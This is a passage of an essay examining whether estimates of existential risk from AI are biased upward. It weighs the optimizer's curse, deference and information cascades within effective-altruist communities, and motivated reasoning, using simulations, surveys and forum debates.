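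Some arguments for alarm also go unwritten, because anyone who sees an easy way to build a catastrophic system has a strong reason not to describe it. This omission lowers estimates, but it probably involves few people, whereas people very commonly lose interest in claims they don't believe.

Sempere's argument left him with an estimate of about 40% that advanced, power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070, and about 10% for doom. He thought estimates of 70% or 80% within our lifetimes were probably wrong. He was therefore sceptical of people far above Ord's 1 in 10, which was close to his own estimate. An employee of 80,000 Hours commented that worries like Sempere's were already part of why their own estimate was around 5%. Marking that 5% down again for selection would count the same worry twice.

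### The optimizer's curse

Before a community could form around AI risk, someone had to single out AI from the many things that might end the world. The highest estimate on a list tends to be too high for purely statistical reasons. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes the paper's simplest example, in which an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Whoever chooses the option with the highest estimate should therefore expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

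The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ, because errors are then less likely to change their order. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures, but this pattern remained.

In everyday rankings, the effect can be modest. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a ranking of charities and found that the top charity typically looked about 25% better than it was. In June 2026, titotal applied the idea to existential threats in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). The simulation works like this:

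1. Draw true probabilities for 100 threats from a power law with an exponent (alpha) of 2, starting at 1 in 10 million. Threats ten times as dangerous are then ten times as rare.
2. Multiply each by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that about 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Cap any estimate above 100%.
3. Take the threat with the highest estimate and compare the estimate with its true probability.
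4. Repeat this several thousand times.

The median overestimate was more than 50,000-fold. In one run, the apparent top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64% and a true probability of 0.00002%.

This result follows from the size of the errors. The largest of 100 draws from a normal curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If each standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, the largest upward error is about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. The typical overestimate is a little smaller because the threat with the largest upward error doesn't always have the highest estimate.

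titotal then varied the assumptions:

| Change to the simulation | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000,000 times |
| Errors of one order of magnitude instead of two | Several hundred times |
| Every threat underestimated 1,000-fold on average | About 10 times |
| Alpha of 1.5, with errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude | Over 100 times |

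Raising alpha to 4 made little difference. The overestimate disappeared only when titotal combined favourable assumptions: few threats, small errors, a very low alpha and a strong bias towards optimism. Combining unfavourable assumptions raised the overestimate to a trillion.

titotal was open about the model's weaknesses. Nobody can check it against real extinction probabilities. The power law is the part he thought most likely to be wrong, because researchers have found such patterns within one kind of disaster, such as earthquakes or wars, and not across different kinds. He said the factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower, and that he wasn't an expert on all the subjects involved. He also thought society should guard against dangers like nuclear war and bioterrorism even if they would not kill everyone.

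Commenters mostly criticised the model's inputs. dan.pandori thought the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because the true risks were too close together and the errors too large. Jack_S objected that the model excludes highly dangerous threats by assumption. The arithmetic supports this objection. With titotal's settings, the most dangerous of the 100 real threats typically has a probability of about 1 in 70,000, and only about one run in 10,000 contains a real threat of 10% or more. titotal chose the starting point of 1 in 10 million so that the top estimates would look roughly like published ones. Published estimates of a few per cent imply tiny true risks if errors are as large as the model assumes, but much larger risks if errors are smaller.

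Dividing Ord's 1 in 10 by 50,000 gives 1 in 500,000. His estimate combines an even chance of highly capable AI this century with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if it arrives. AI has advanced too much for anyone to cut the first figure by much, so nearly all of the reduction has to come from the second, which would fall to about 1 in 250,000. Accepting that would require extraordinary confidence that such machines are safe, but nothing in the simulation is about AI. Daniel_Friedrich made a related complaint in the comments, that a correction meant to express modesty may commit you to a very confident view about how AI will turn out.

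### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommended a Bayesian correction, which they described as disciplined skepticism. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) recalls that another paper proposed much the same remedy a year later. You start with a prior, meaning what you would expect of such a threat before studying it, and then move only part of the way from the prior to the new estimate. With everything in base-10 logarithms:

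corrected estimate = prior + *w* × (new estimate − prior), where *w* = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *e*²)

Here *t* is how widely true risks vary and *e* is the typical error of an estimate, both in orders of magnitude. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 in 100,000, true risks vary by one order of magnitude, and someone estimates the risk from AI at 10%. The base-10 logarithms of the median and the estimate are −5 and −1. If the typical error is also one order of magnitude, *w* is ½, so the logarithm of the corrected estimate is −5 + ½ × 4 = −3, which is a risk of 0.1%.

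| Typical error | Corrected median | Corrected average | Corrected median if the prior is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 3) | 1.6% | 2.7% | 4% |
| 1 order (a factor of 10) | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 2 orders (a factor of 100) | 0.006% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

The averages are higher than the medians because there is some chance the risk is much larger than the median. The average is the right figure for decisions based on expected value.

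The formula doesn't include the number of threats considered, so for a given prior and error size, a 10% estimate needs the same correction whether AI was the only threat considered or the highest-ranked of a hundred. This answers the objection that people who never ranked any threats can't suffer from the curse. titotal answers it differently, arguing that people get asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody else had already ranked AI highly.

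The prior matters about as much as the error. If an estimate of 10% has an error of one order of magnitude, a prior centred on 1 in 100,000 with a spread of one order lowers it to 0.1%, while a prior with the same spread centred on 1 in 1,000 lowers it only to 1%. The first prior gives only about a 1 in 30,000 chance that a threat carries a risk of 10% or more. That may be sensible for asteroids, but it is sensible for machines more capable than people only if they belong in the same class, and we can't settle that with statistics. Jim Buhler raised this problem in the comments. Evaluators can compare a new charity with many others whose results they know, but nobody has a similar record for existential threats.

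The correction is also meant for raw estimates. GiveWell divides one of its deworming figures by about 8 because the figure relies heavily on a single trial. titotal looked for comparable adjustments in published estimates of existential risk and found none. But Ord's 1 in 10 is an overall judgment, and he may already have taken into account how rarely predicted catastrophes happen. If he did this well, his figure needs no further correction. titotal reasonably doubts that people adjust by the right amount when they do it by feel, but they might adjust too much as well as too little.

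The correction can also change the ranking of threats if some estimates are less reliable than others. If all the estimates are equally unreliable, the threat with the highest estimate should still rank first, as MaxReith pointed out in the comments. titotal simulated 50 "grounded" threats with errors of one order of magnitude and 50 "speculative" ones with errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. A comment on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general point that the top option can predictably be the wrong one when some estimates are much less reliable than others.

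Ord rated AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Under the first prior in the table, if the nuclear estimate has an error of half an order of magnitude, its corrected average is 0.07%. If the AI estimate has an error of two orders, its corrected average is 0.05%, slightly below nuclear war. If the error is one order, the average is 0.4%, well above nuclear war. So the case for putting AI first could hold after a great deal of shrinkage, but it would fail if the errors were as large as titotal assumes and the nuclear estimate were much more reliable.

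### How large are the errors?

titotal took the figure of two orders of magnitude from the spread of answers that experts and forecasters give. On some questions, the highest and lowest answers are 11 orders apart. Disagreement is a rough guide to error at best. It can exaggerate the error of a careful estimate, because the spread includes people who gave the question little thought. It can also hide error, because a mistake that everybody makes produces no disagreement at all. Ord's own warning that his figures could easily be off by a factor of three corresponds to half an order of magnitude, the first row of the table. Even then, with a prior of 1 in 100,000, a raw estimate of 10% would shrink to 1.6%.

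The simulation also treats each threat's error as independent. In practice, someone who is gloomy about humanity's ability to handle any danger will overrate AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. These shared errors don't change how the threats rank, so they don't contribute to the optimizer's curse. If half of the variance in the errors is shared, the spread of the errors that can change the ranking falls from 2 orders of magnitude to about 1.4, and by titotal's rule of thumb the overestimate falls from 50,000 times to roughly 3,000. titotal agreed that allowing for correlation would probably shrink the effect. General gloom would still make every estimate too high, but not because of the ranking.

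Evidence that arrives after the ranking is a better test, because a second, independent estimate of the top-ranked threat has new errors that weren't selected for being high. In titotal's simulation, this second estimate would typically be tens of thousands of times lower than the first.

Jack_S argued that nothing like this has happened to AI. Several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it, and researchers from different backgrounds, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have since come to share the concern. Jack_S also cited newer evidence about AI's hacking abilities, its possible help with engineered pandemics, and signs of scheming. titotal thinks the later estimates may repeat the original error, because the people who study existential risk are closely connected and influence each other. He notes that Yudkowsky considered a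 war fought with nanotechnology the top threat in 1999, and replaced it with AI only in the early 2000s.

Much of the newer evidence is independent of any early ranking, since the result of testing whether a model can break into a computer doesn't depend on what anyone believed in 2005. This evidence reduces the uncertainty about whether AI will be powerful and whether it will misbehave. But no experiment tests whether a powerful AI that misbehaves would end humanity, and most of the remaining error is probably in estimates of that last step.

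The main evidence forecasters have for that step is each other's judgment. Suppose 16 people's estimates average 10%, and each estimate has a typical error of two orders of magnitude. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the typical error by four, to half an order of magnitude, and the first prior gives a corrected median of 1.6%. If all 16 people took their figure from the same person, the error stays at two orders of magnitude, and the corrected median is 0.006%.

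## Deference: how many independent opinions are there?

Longtermists' estimates of AI risk are only partly independent, because many longtermists defer to each other. Deferring lets people use research they have no time to repeat, as Cotton-Barratt notes in *Deferring* (2022), but it also makes it hard to tell how many of them have examined the question themselves.

### Impressions and double counting

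A person can hold both an independent impression, based on the arguments alone, and an all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others believe. The EA Forum's entry *Independent impression* traces the distinction to 2008, when a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias complained that people's opinions "before they factored in the opinions of the others" had no accepted term. Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

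Double counting happens when listeners mistake an all-things-considered view for an independent impression. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that this was happening with AI timelines, and that everything the community knew about them might come from about ten people. Clarke expected this to cause overconfidence, since people would think they had more evidence than they did, and suspected a similar problem with P(doom).

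A commenter on Clarke's post remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said smart people they trusted expected it. The commenter traced the view back through a couple of those people to Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions were closer to one independent opinion, but it came from somebody well placed to know, and the forecast came true about a year later.

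People can also defer without noticing. Another commenter described hearing that AI is some number of years away for certain technical reasons. You may think the reasons persuaded you when you simply trusted the speaker, who may also have left out the counterarguments.

### What correlation costs

Statisticians can say how much shared error reduces the value of a crowd. Suppose *n* people's errors have the same variance, σ² (the square of their typical size), and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of their average is then σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) ÷ *n*. For independent opinions it would be σ² ÷ *n*, so the group is worth only this many independent opinions:

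effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Value of 50 opinions | Value of 500 opinions | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 | No limit |
| 0.02 | 25 | 46 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At ρ = 0.5, 50 opinions count as about two independent opinions, and 450 more add almost nothing. The 16 people in the earlier example, whose estimates averaged 10%, would also count as about two, which lowers the corrected risk from 1.6% to about 0.02%.

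Fairly ordinary deference is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5 between people's errors. Suppose 50 people each average their independent impression, in log-odds, with the estimate of one person they all respect. If everyone's impression is equally unreliable, including the respected person's, the errors in any two of the 50 final estimates have a correlation of 0.5. Deferring reduces each person's typical error by about 29%, but it makes the typical error of the group's average about 3.6 times as large as it would have been if all 50 had reported their independent impressions.

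So deferring can be sensible for each member and still make the community's average worse, which is the main argument for keeping both estimates and saying which one you are reporting. Nobody has measured ρ for AI risk, and deference isn't its only source. People who read the same books and overlook the same possibility will make the same mistake even if they never hear each other's estimates.

### Cascades

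Deference can do more damage when people hear each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. Economists call the result an information cascade. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be high or low, each person's private research gives the right answer two times in three, and people announce their verdicts one at a time.

1. The first person announces what their research suggests.
2. The second person does the same. (If their research contradicts the first verdict, the evidence is balanced, and we assume they go with their own.)
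3. Suppose both said "high". A third person whose research suggests "low" has two answers against one, and sensibly says "high".
4. The third person would have said "high" whatever their research showed, so the fourth learns nothing from that verdict and faces the same choice. So does everybody after them.

The first two people are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so when they agree, they are wrong one time in five. The chance of error is still one in five after a hundred others have followed them. If 101 people had instead voted based on their own research, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

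Real forecasters usually give probabilities and publish arguments rather than just saying "high" or "low", so listeners can recover some of the evidence. A cascade is also fragile, because a single strong public result can outweigh the two answers that started it. But people will give that result enough weight only if they realise how little research the consensus is based on.

### Whom people follow

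Deference seems to be common in EA. *Deference Culture in EA* (Joey, 2022) traces it partly to GiveWell, which exists because evaluating charities is too much work for a typical donor. Joey often met highly involved members who still deferred to others about which cause to work on, without looking into it themselves.

The best data on whom people in these communities follow come from an October 2022 survey by Clarke, which asked EA Forum and LessWrong users to name, in order, the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. It received 91 responses. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, found that respondents' own "inside view" and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for Open Philanthropy, each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each named roughly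 twice as often as anybody below them. Weighting the three choices 3, 2 and 1 changed the order a little, but not the overall picture.

Clarke and McCaffary also grouped some of these people because their views rest on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in an Open Philanthropy cluster, and Yudkowsky and MIRI in another. The grouping is reasonable, though people who share a method can still reach different answers. One forecaster who put their own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet got a median of about 2030, roughly twenty years earlier than hers.

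The prominence of "inside view" is some evidence against the idea that everybody copies a few leaders. But Clarke suspected that people with their own views had been more eager to respond, because having such views is considered impressive. Another user suggested that the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent, who had probably answered "inside view", later admitted that their view had consisted largely of confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. Clarke also thought that some of the less frequently named people probably deferred to the more frequently named ones, which would mean there are fewer independent sources than the list suggests.

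Anyone could take the survey, so its 91 respondents may not represent the forums, let alone professional AI safety researchers. Respondents didn't report how much weight they gave to each name, so we can't use the survey to calculate ρ. It also covered timelines rather than risk.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since. Newer surveys mostly ask what people think, and it is often unclear how independent the answers are. For example, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) polled attendees at an event where they could also read each other's memos. One reader worried that the memos had shaped the answers on resource allocation. The reply was that many attendees had probably responded before reading them.

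### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky

The most detailed argument about deference on the risk itself concerns Yudkowsky. In an essay known as "Death with Dignity", he wrote as though AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) responded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate was in the low to middle single digits, in percent. He thought many people were more frightened than they needed to be because they had deferred to a few visible figures, either directly or through others who had deferred to them. He worried most about newcomers, who may not know how widely views differ.

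He supported this with a list of forecasts:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, with human extinction as the default result.
- In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with little computing power writing an AI that would rapidly improve itself. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.
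- By the early 2010s, he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.

Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full record would look better. So the list can show that Yudkowsky has been overconfident, but not how his record compares with other people's.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that people without a "mixed track record" mostly hadn't made any big claims. In his view, Yudkowsky had proved to be one of the few best thinkers on a very hard subject, and deferring to him was mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, not for copying his probabilities. Ngo also argued that judging people by how well calibrated they sound favors those who report all-things-considered views over those who report independent impressions. Others will then defer to the people who sound more sensible,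 he thought, and the community will end up "deferring to people who are deferring to people who...".

Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities. I think he's right, and the charge of inflation is about the probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed how much can depend on them. If AI is 99.99% likely to destroy humanity, as Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky believed, then preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one world in 10,000. If the figure is below 50%, it matters in more than half of worlds. Ngo answered that people should divide their resources between whole worldviews instead of averaging probabilities, but Shah pointed out that they would still have to decide how much each worldview gets.

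Ngo's strongest evidence for Yudkowsky was that the EA community had moved a long way towards his views over the previous decade. That shift is impressive if members moved because they checked his arguments, but if they moved because they trusted him, counting their agreement as further evidence counts his opinion twice.

Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't properly defended his main claim about how much to defer, and said he might drop one of his examples. He stood by the claim that Yudkowsky's opinions influence people apart from his arguments, because "Death with Dignity" had caused a great stir while containing hardly any new arguments. The stir is good evidence that people paid attention to what Yudkowsky believed, but weaker evidence that their own estimates changed, because nobody recorded those before and after the essay appeared.

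### Thinking alike without deferring

Carla Zoe Cremer, who wrote about her experience of EA between 2015 and 2020, was worried about the community as a whole. Its members prefer "value-aligned" colleagues because they want to do as much good as possible with each dollar and hour, and a team that already agrees on the basics works faster. Cremer couldn't find a clear definition of the term. A later critique that builds on hers, *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, argues that in practice it usually means accepting a package of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just being dedicated to doing good.

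Cremer thought three features of the movement strengthened this preference. Members already had similar backgrounds, a few central organisations controlled much of the money and many of the jobs, and members greatly admired people they considered highly intelligent. Leaders hired and funded people who thought as they did. Anyone puzzled by a leader's decision might keep quiet for fear of seeming slow, and people who didn't fit in left or never joined. Members could then dismiss outside critics as less rational.

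Cremer complained that members would adjust their probabilities of extreme events to account for extreme predictions because other members had made them. Giving some weight to every peer's view raises everybody's estimate if only community members count as peers and some of them expect disaster. Giving the same weight to outsiders who don't expect disaster would lower it again.

Her evidence was mostly personal, as she acknowledged. The figures she cited concern ethics. In 2019, 81% of respondents to EA's own survey favoured consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results, compared with about 23% of philosophers. This shows that members think alike about morality, but not that they make the same mistakes about AI, since two consequentialists can disagree about whether a machine would seek power. Shared assumptions about technology or intelligence would matter more.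 Cremer suspected that members held these too, but she had no data.

### When deferring is reasonable

Most people can't investigate AI risk for themselves, and they would be foolish to ignore those who have. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes much further, arguing that you should give almost no weight to the view you personally find most persuasive and should instead adopt an idealised consensus of experts. If so, a newcomer is right to drop their own guess in favour of better-informed people's estimates.

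But this argument doesn't imply that longtermists should defer to other longtermists, because the relevant experts may be outside the community. According to a comment in the debate over *In defence of epistemic modesty*, specialists who look at the rationalist community's answers in their own fields are usually very unimpressed, even when they sympathise with the general view. On AI risk, it is also unclear who the experts are.

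Philip Trammell offers a better defence in *Ingroup deference*. He thinks you should move towards a group's unusual belief if its members started with ordinary opinions and changed them because of something they learned, and away from it if they held the belief from the start. People who have followed a community closely can sometimes tell which happened.

In his worked example, half the population starts out giving a claim a probability of 1/3, and the other half gives it 1/2. A researcher studies the claim and then announces a probability of 1/2. Her research had a 1 in 10 chance of justifying an increase of 1/6, the same chance of justifying a decrease of 1/6, and an 8 in 10 chance of showing nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether she started at 1/3 and found evidence for the claim or started at 1/2 and found nothing. The second is eight times as likely, so they should raise their own probability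 by only 1/9 of 1/6, or about two percentage points. Someone who knows that she started at 1/3 should raise theirs by the full 1/6, or about 17 points.

Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, publicly dismissed the danger of AI before coming to take it seriously, which makes his opinion worth more. Others who worry about AI came from a tradition that had expected dramatic technological change for decades. Ngo objected that a long-standing fondness for science-fiction possibilities might deserve credit if such possibilities keep coming true. Trammell replied that outsiders can see this record too, so longtermists need some reason to think they are reading it better than everyone else. He also warned against dismissing sceptics because they haven't studied the arguments. Mark Zuckerberg's lack of worry is also evidence if he knows that Yudkowsky has spent decades on the subject.

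Defenders can also point out that the community reads and argues with people whose estimates differ widely, including Garfinkel (single digits), Sempere (10%) and Yudkowsky (near certainty). That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody copies a single number. But the spread of estimates reflects only the errors people don't share, so a bias common to all of them wouldn't show up in it.

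### Which way the errors go

Deference spreads underestimates of AI risk as well as overestimates. Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a median in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* expected the report to affect millions of dollars in funding. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her original median no longer looks plausible, mainly because she underestimated how fast the effective computing power behind AI would grow. People who adopted that median expected transformative AI too late, which would have lowered their estimates of the risk in the next few decades.

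Concern for what others think can also lower estimates. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one researcher recalled worrying that reporting high probabilities in a 2020 survey would make the community look weird, though they reported them anyway. Some forecasters say they would change their estimates substantially if their peers did, and peers can become less worried as well as more. A commenter on Clarke's post described an effect that raises estimates, "anti-deference", where members become more confident that powerful AI is close after hearing a well-known sceptic such as the psychologist Gary Marcus.

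Deference can also spread mistakes about what to do. *The problem of graceful deference* argues that deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. That mistake would have made the field's work less useful without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

Deference creates a bias towards alarm only if it is combined with something that decides who speaks first, and selection could do this. Suppose that, in the same cascade, people whose research suggests "low" are half as likely to speak up, and listeners don't allow for this. If the risk really is low, a third of people get "high" and two-thirds get "low", but half of the low group stay silent, so the speakers are evenly split. The first pair to agree is then as likely to say "high" as "low", and the chance of a false alarm rises from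 one in five to one in two. If the risk is high, the chance of false reassurance falls from one in five to one in 17.

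## Money, status and identity: the charge of motivated reasoning

The charge of motivated reasoning is more personal than the charges of selection and deference. Critics say that people who work on AI risk would lose a lot if they decided the risk was small, so they weigh the evidence in a way that avoids that conclusion.

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed decades of psychological experiments and distinguished two goals people can have when they reason. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer.

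Kunda thought that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias affects how they build the case. Someone who hopes to do well at university may remember more of their past successes than failures, and may invent a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they reasoned from evidence, and they don't notice that they also know things that would support the opposite conclusion.

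People accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong, so motives matter most where the evidence leaves several answers defensible, as with the chance that a misbehaving AI would end humanity. Motives can also influence the choice of method. Pierson and Gibert ask whether forecasts of the distant future's population should start from the universe's theoretical capacity or from ordinary demographic projections. Someone who wants longtermist work to look valuable can choose theoretical capacity and defend that choice sincerely.

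Motivated reasoning can produce distortions that are each too small to notice. In 2021, Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the EA organisation Rethink Priorities, published a critique of motivated reasoning in EA that quotes a medical researcher's confession. A start-up had paid the medical researcher well to assess its new device and had never applied pressure. About a decade after the work ended, the researcher reread the study and found that they had slightly favoured the device in nearly every choice. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable on its own.

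Small biases could compound into a large error in a risk estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn, and an unbiased person would give each a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The overall risk is then about 4.7%. Someone who leans towards alarm and says 70% each time gets 11.8%, and someone who leans towards reassurance and says 50% gets 1.6%. A reviewer who checked any single step would probably accept 50%, 60% or 70%.

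### What people could lose

Zhang wanted independent reviewers to evaluate EA's leading organisations, but he left out the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, because he thought nearly everyone in EA depended too heavily on its money to judge it freely. A researcher who depends on that money can guess which conclusions are safe for their funding without being told.

But longtermist funders have also offered to pay for disagreement. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15% if AGI arrived by 2070. It offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, so the prize was the same in either direction. However, the fund itself judged whether an entry had changed its mind, and entrants who hoped for later grants might have worried about how a low estimate would look. The fund dissolved after FTX,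 the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, went bankrupt that November.

Financial incentives can also favor lower risk forecasts. Many technical safety researchers could probably earn more at a company that builds AI, so concluding that AI is safe might lead them to better-paid work.

The effect of status is harder to determine. In the discussion of Zhang's critique, one reader noted that people judge each other's reasoning partly by whether they agree on important topics, which makes a dissenting newcomer look naive. Another noticed an urge to upvote anything critical of EA, because self-criticism felt like part of the group's identity. So a member can gain standing by dissenting, though this reader wondered whether a harsher critic from outside the group would be as welcome.

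Dissenters can also lose trust by how they act on their views. After three people from one forecasting organisation launched an AI start-up, an EA Forum commenter suggested that such organisations should hire more carefully. The commenter valued having forecasters with different opinions, but only if the less worried ones didn't use what they learned to profit from speeding up AI. The concern is reasonable, but an employer who acted on it would probably end up with fewer forecasters who think the risk is low.

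Work can also become part of a person's identity. One of Zhang's readers proposed "load-bearing delusions" as a less polite name for motivated reasoning. Someone who needs to believe that their work is useful may be unable to accept even very good reasons to think it is worthless. This presumably gets worse with time, since someone who has spent ten years on AI safety would have more to regret than someone who started last month.

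The wish to be useful, however, would favour estimates between about 5% and 50% over both 0.1% and 99%, because it is more comfortable to believe that the danger is serious and that people like oneself can reduce it. Someone who thinks doom is practically certain will usually think that the work can do little to prevent it. The motive could help sustain a figure like Ord's 1 in 10, but it is a poor explanation of Yudkowsky's near-certainty.

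### Zhang's examples

Zhang thought motivated reasoning was most likely where people have ideological reasons to prefer an answer, get little feedback, and rarely meet respected outsiders who disagree. He judged that EA did badly on all three. He admitted that his list was one-sided, since it left out EA's habit of open and vigorous debate.

His test was that honest mistakes should fall on both sides, while motivated ones should mostly flatter the person making them. If motivated reasoning is common, a careful second look should usually lower an organisation's estimate of its own impact. He gave several examples:

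- 80,000 Hours published a review in 2018 of the career changes it had brought about. When Ajeya Cotra asked some of the people behind the top cases more detailed questions, several gave the organisation much less credit than it had claimed.
- Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, discounted future donations by 3.5% a year in a 2015 estimate. Other EA organisations were then implying rates of about 10–20%. It also assumed that only 5% of members would drop out each year, which proved too optimistic.
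- ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, published an estimate of its cost-effectiveness, and an unconnected reviewer arrived at a noticeably lower one. The reviewer thought ALLFED was unusually transparent, not unusually bad, and still rated its impact as fairly large.

ALLFED was the only longtermist case. The examples are all organisations' estimates of their own impact, not estimates of risk, and charities of every kind have reason to overstate their impact. Someone could exaggerate what their work achieves and still judge the danger quite fairly.

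A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy offered a counterexample, replying that whenever they investigated an AI project, they found it nearly as likely to do harm as good. That was an unwelcome finding for someone whose job was to fund such projects. But it led them to fund mostly research and training, which brings more people into the field.

Zhang agreed that he had not chosen his examples at random. He concluded that there was strong evidence of *some* motivated reasoning in EA and some chance that it was common, but not enough evidence to say more. He suggested that someone go through a representative sample of EA's impact assessments and arguments. A year later, he judged that his critique had mostly wasted people's time. He knew of no decision it had improved, and he had treated EA as a single group although a fairly small number of people make the important decisions.

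### Taylor on short timelines

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a harsher accusation in 2019, calling the belief in near-term AGI a scam and arguing that people who predict AGI soon attract more funding. Her precedents included Henry Markram's 2009 prediction that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019. His Human Brain Project got €1.3 billion from the EU, though many people already considered it a failure by 2013. She also cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which aimed to build intelligent machines and fell far short. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the Japanese threat to win government money.

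Taylor thought secrecy made the problem worse. An organisation could say that AGI was probably less than 20 years away but that explaining why would bring it even closer, so nobody could check the claim. Someone well regarded in the AI risk field had discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments for much the same reason. She didn't think most of these people were consciously lying.

Taylor's critics objected to the word "scam", which suggests fraud, when she was mostly describing sincere people with unconscious biases. They also disputed the direction of the bias. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, had good reason to sound cautious, and in 2019 many prominent researchers said AGI was far off. One commenter pointed out that a researcher could get most of the rewards by saying that AGI was distant but that narrower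 AI would have profound effects. Another thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay "proving" bias towards long timelines, or towards either American political party, but Taylor answered that she couldn't have written one as compelling.

Taylor also said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for short timelines convincing. This admission weakens the essay as a debunking argument, because Vavova's rule requires an independent reason for suspicion, and Taylor's reason depended partly on having already judged the arguments weak.

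AI has since advanced much faster than she expected. One participant in the original discussion returned six years later to say that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right in 2019 that people were underrating it. Anyone who had discounted short timelines because of who profited from them would have made their own forecast less accurate. This doesn't show that the estimates of danger are right, but it is a reason not to treat a motive as a sign of error.

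### Watching the community from outside

Unlike Taylor and Zhang, who wrote about people they knew, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community as outside researchers in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined its forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and argued that its methods of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Their opening example is a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety research on the community's forums. The student could follow this path without spending much time with people who reject its premises.

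Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about computer science professors who used Future Fund money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching. They thought of it as just another grant, and she wished they had asked about the ideology behind it. Their case suggests that some researchers received the money without first adopting that ideology. Ahmed also kept meeting people in EA-branded clothing who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. The community seems to have been a large part of the appeal for them, which gives them something to lose, but they didn't have to agree with everything to join.

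The study describes how a community holds together, but it doesn't measure whether belonging to it changes anyone's risk estimate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. It proposes requiring researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders can challenge their claims. That would be useful whether the errors came from motives, deference or carelessness.

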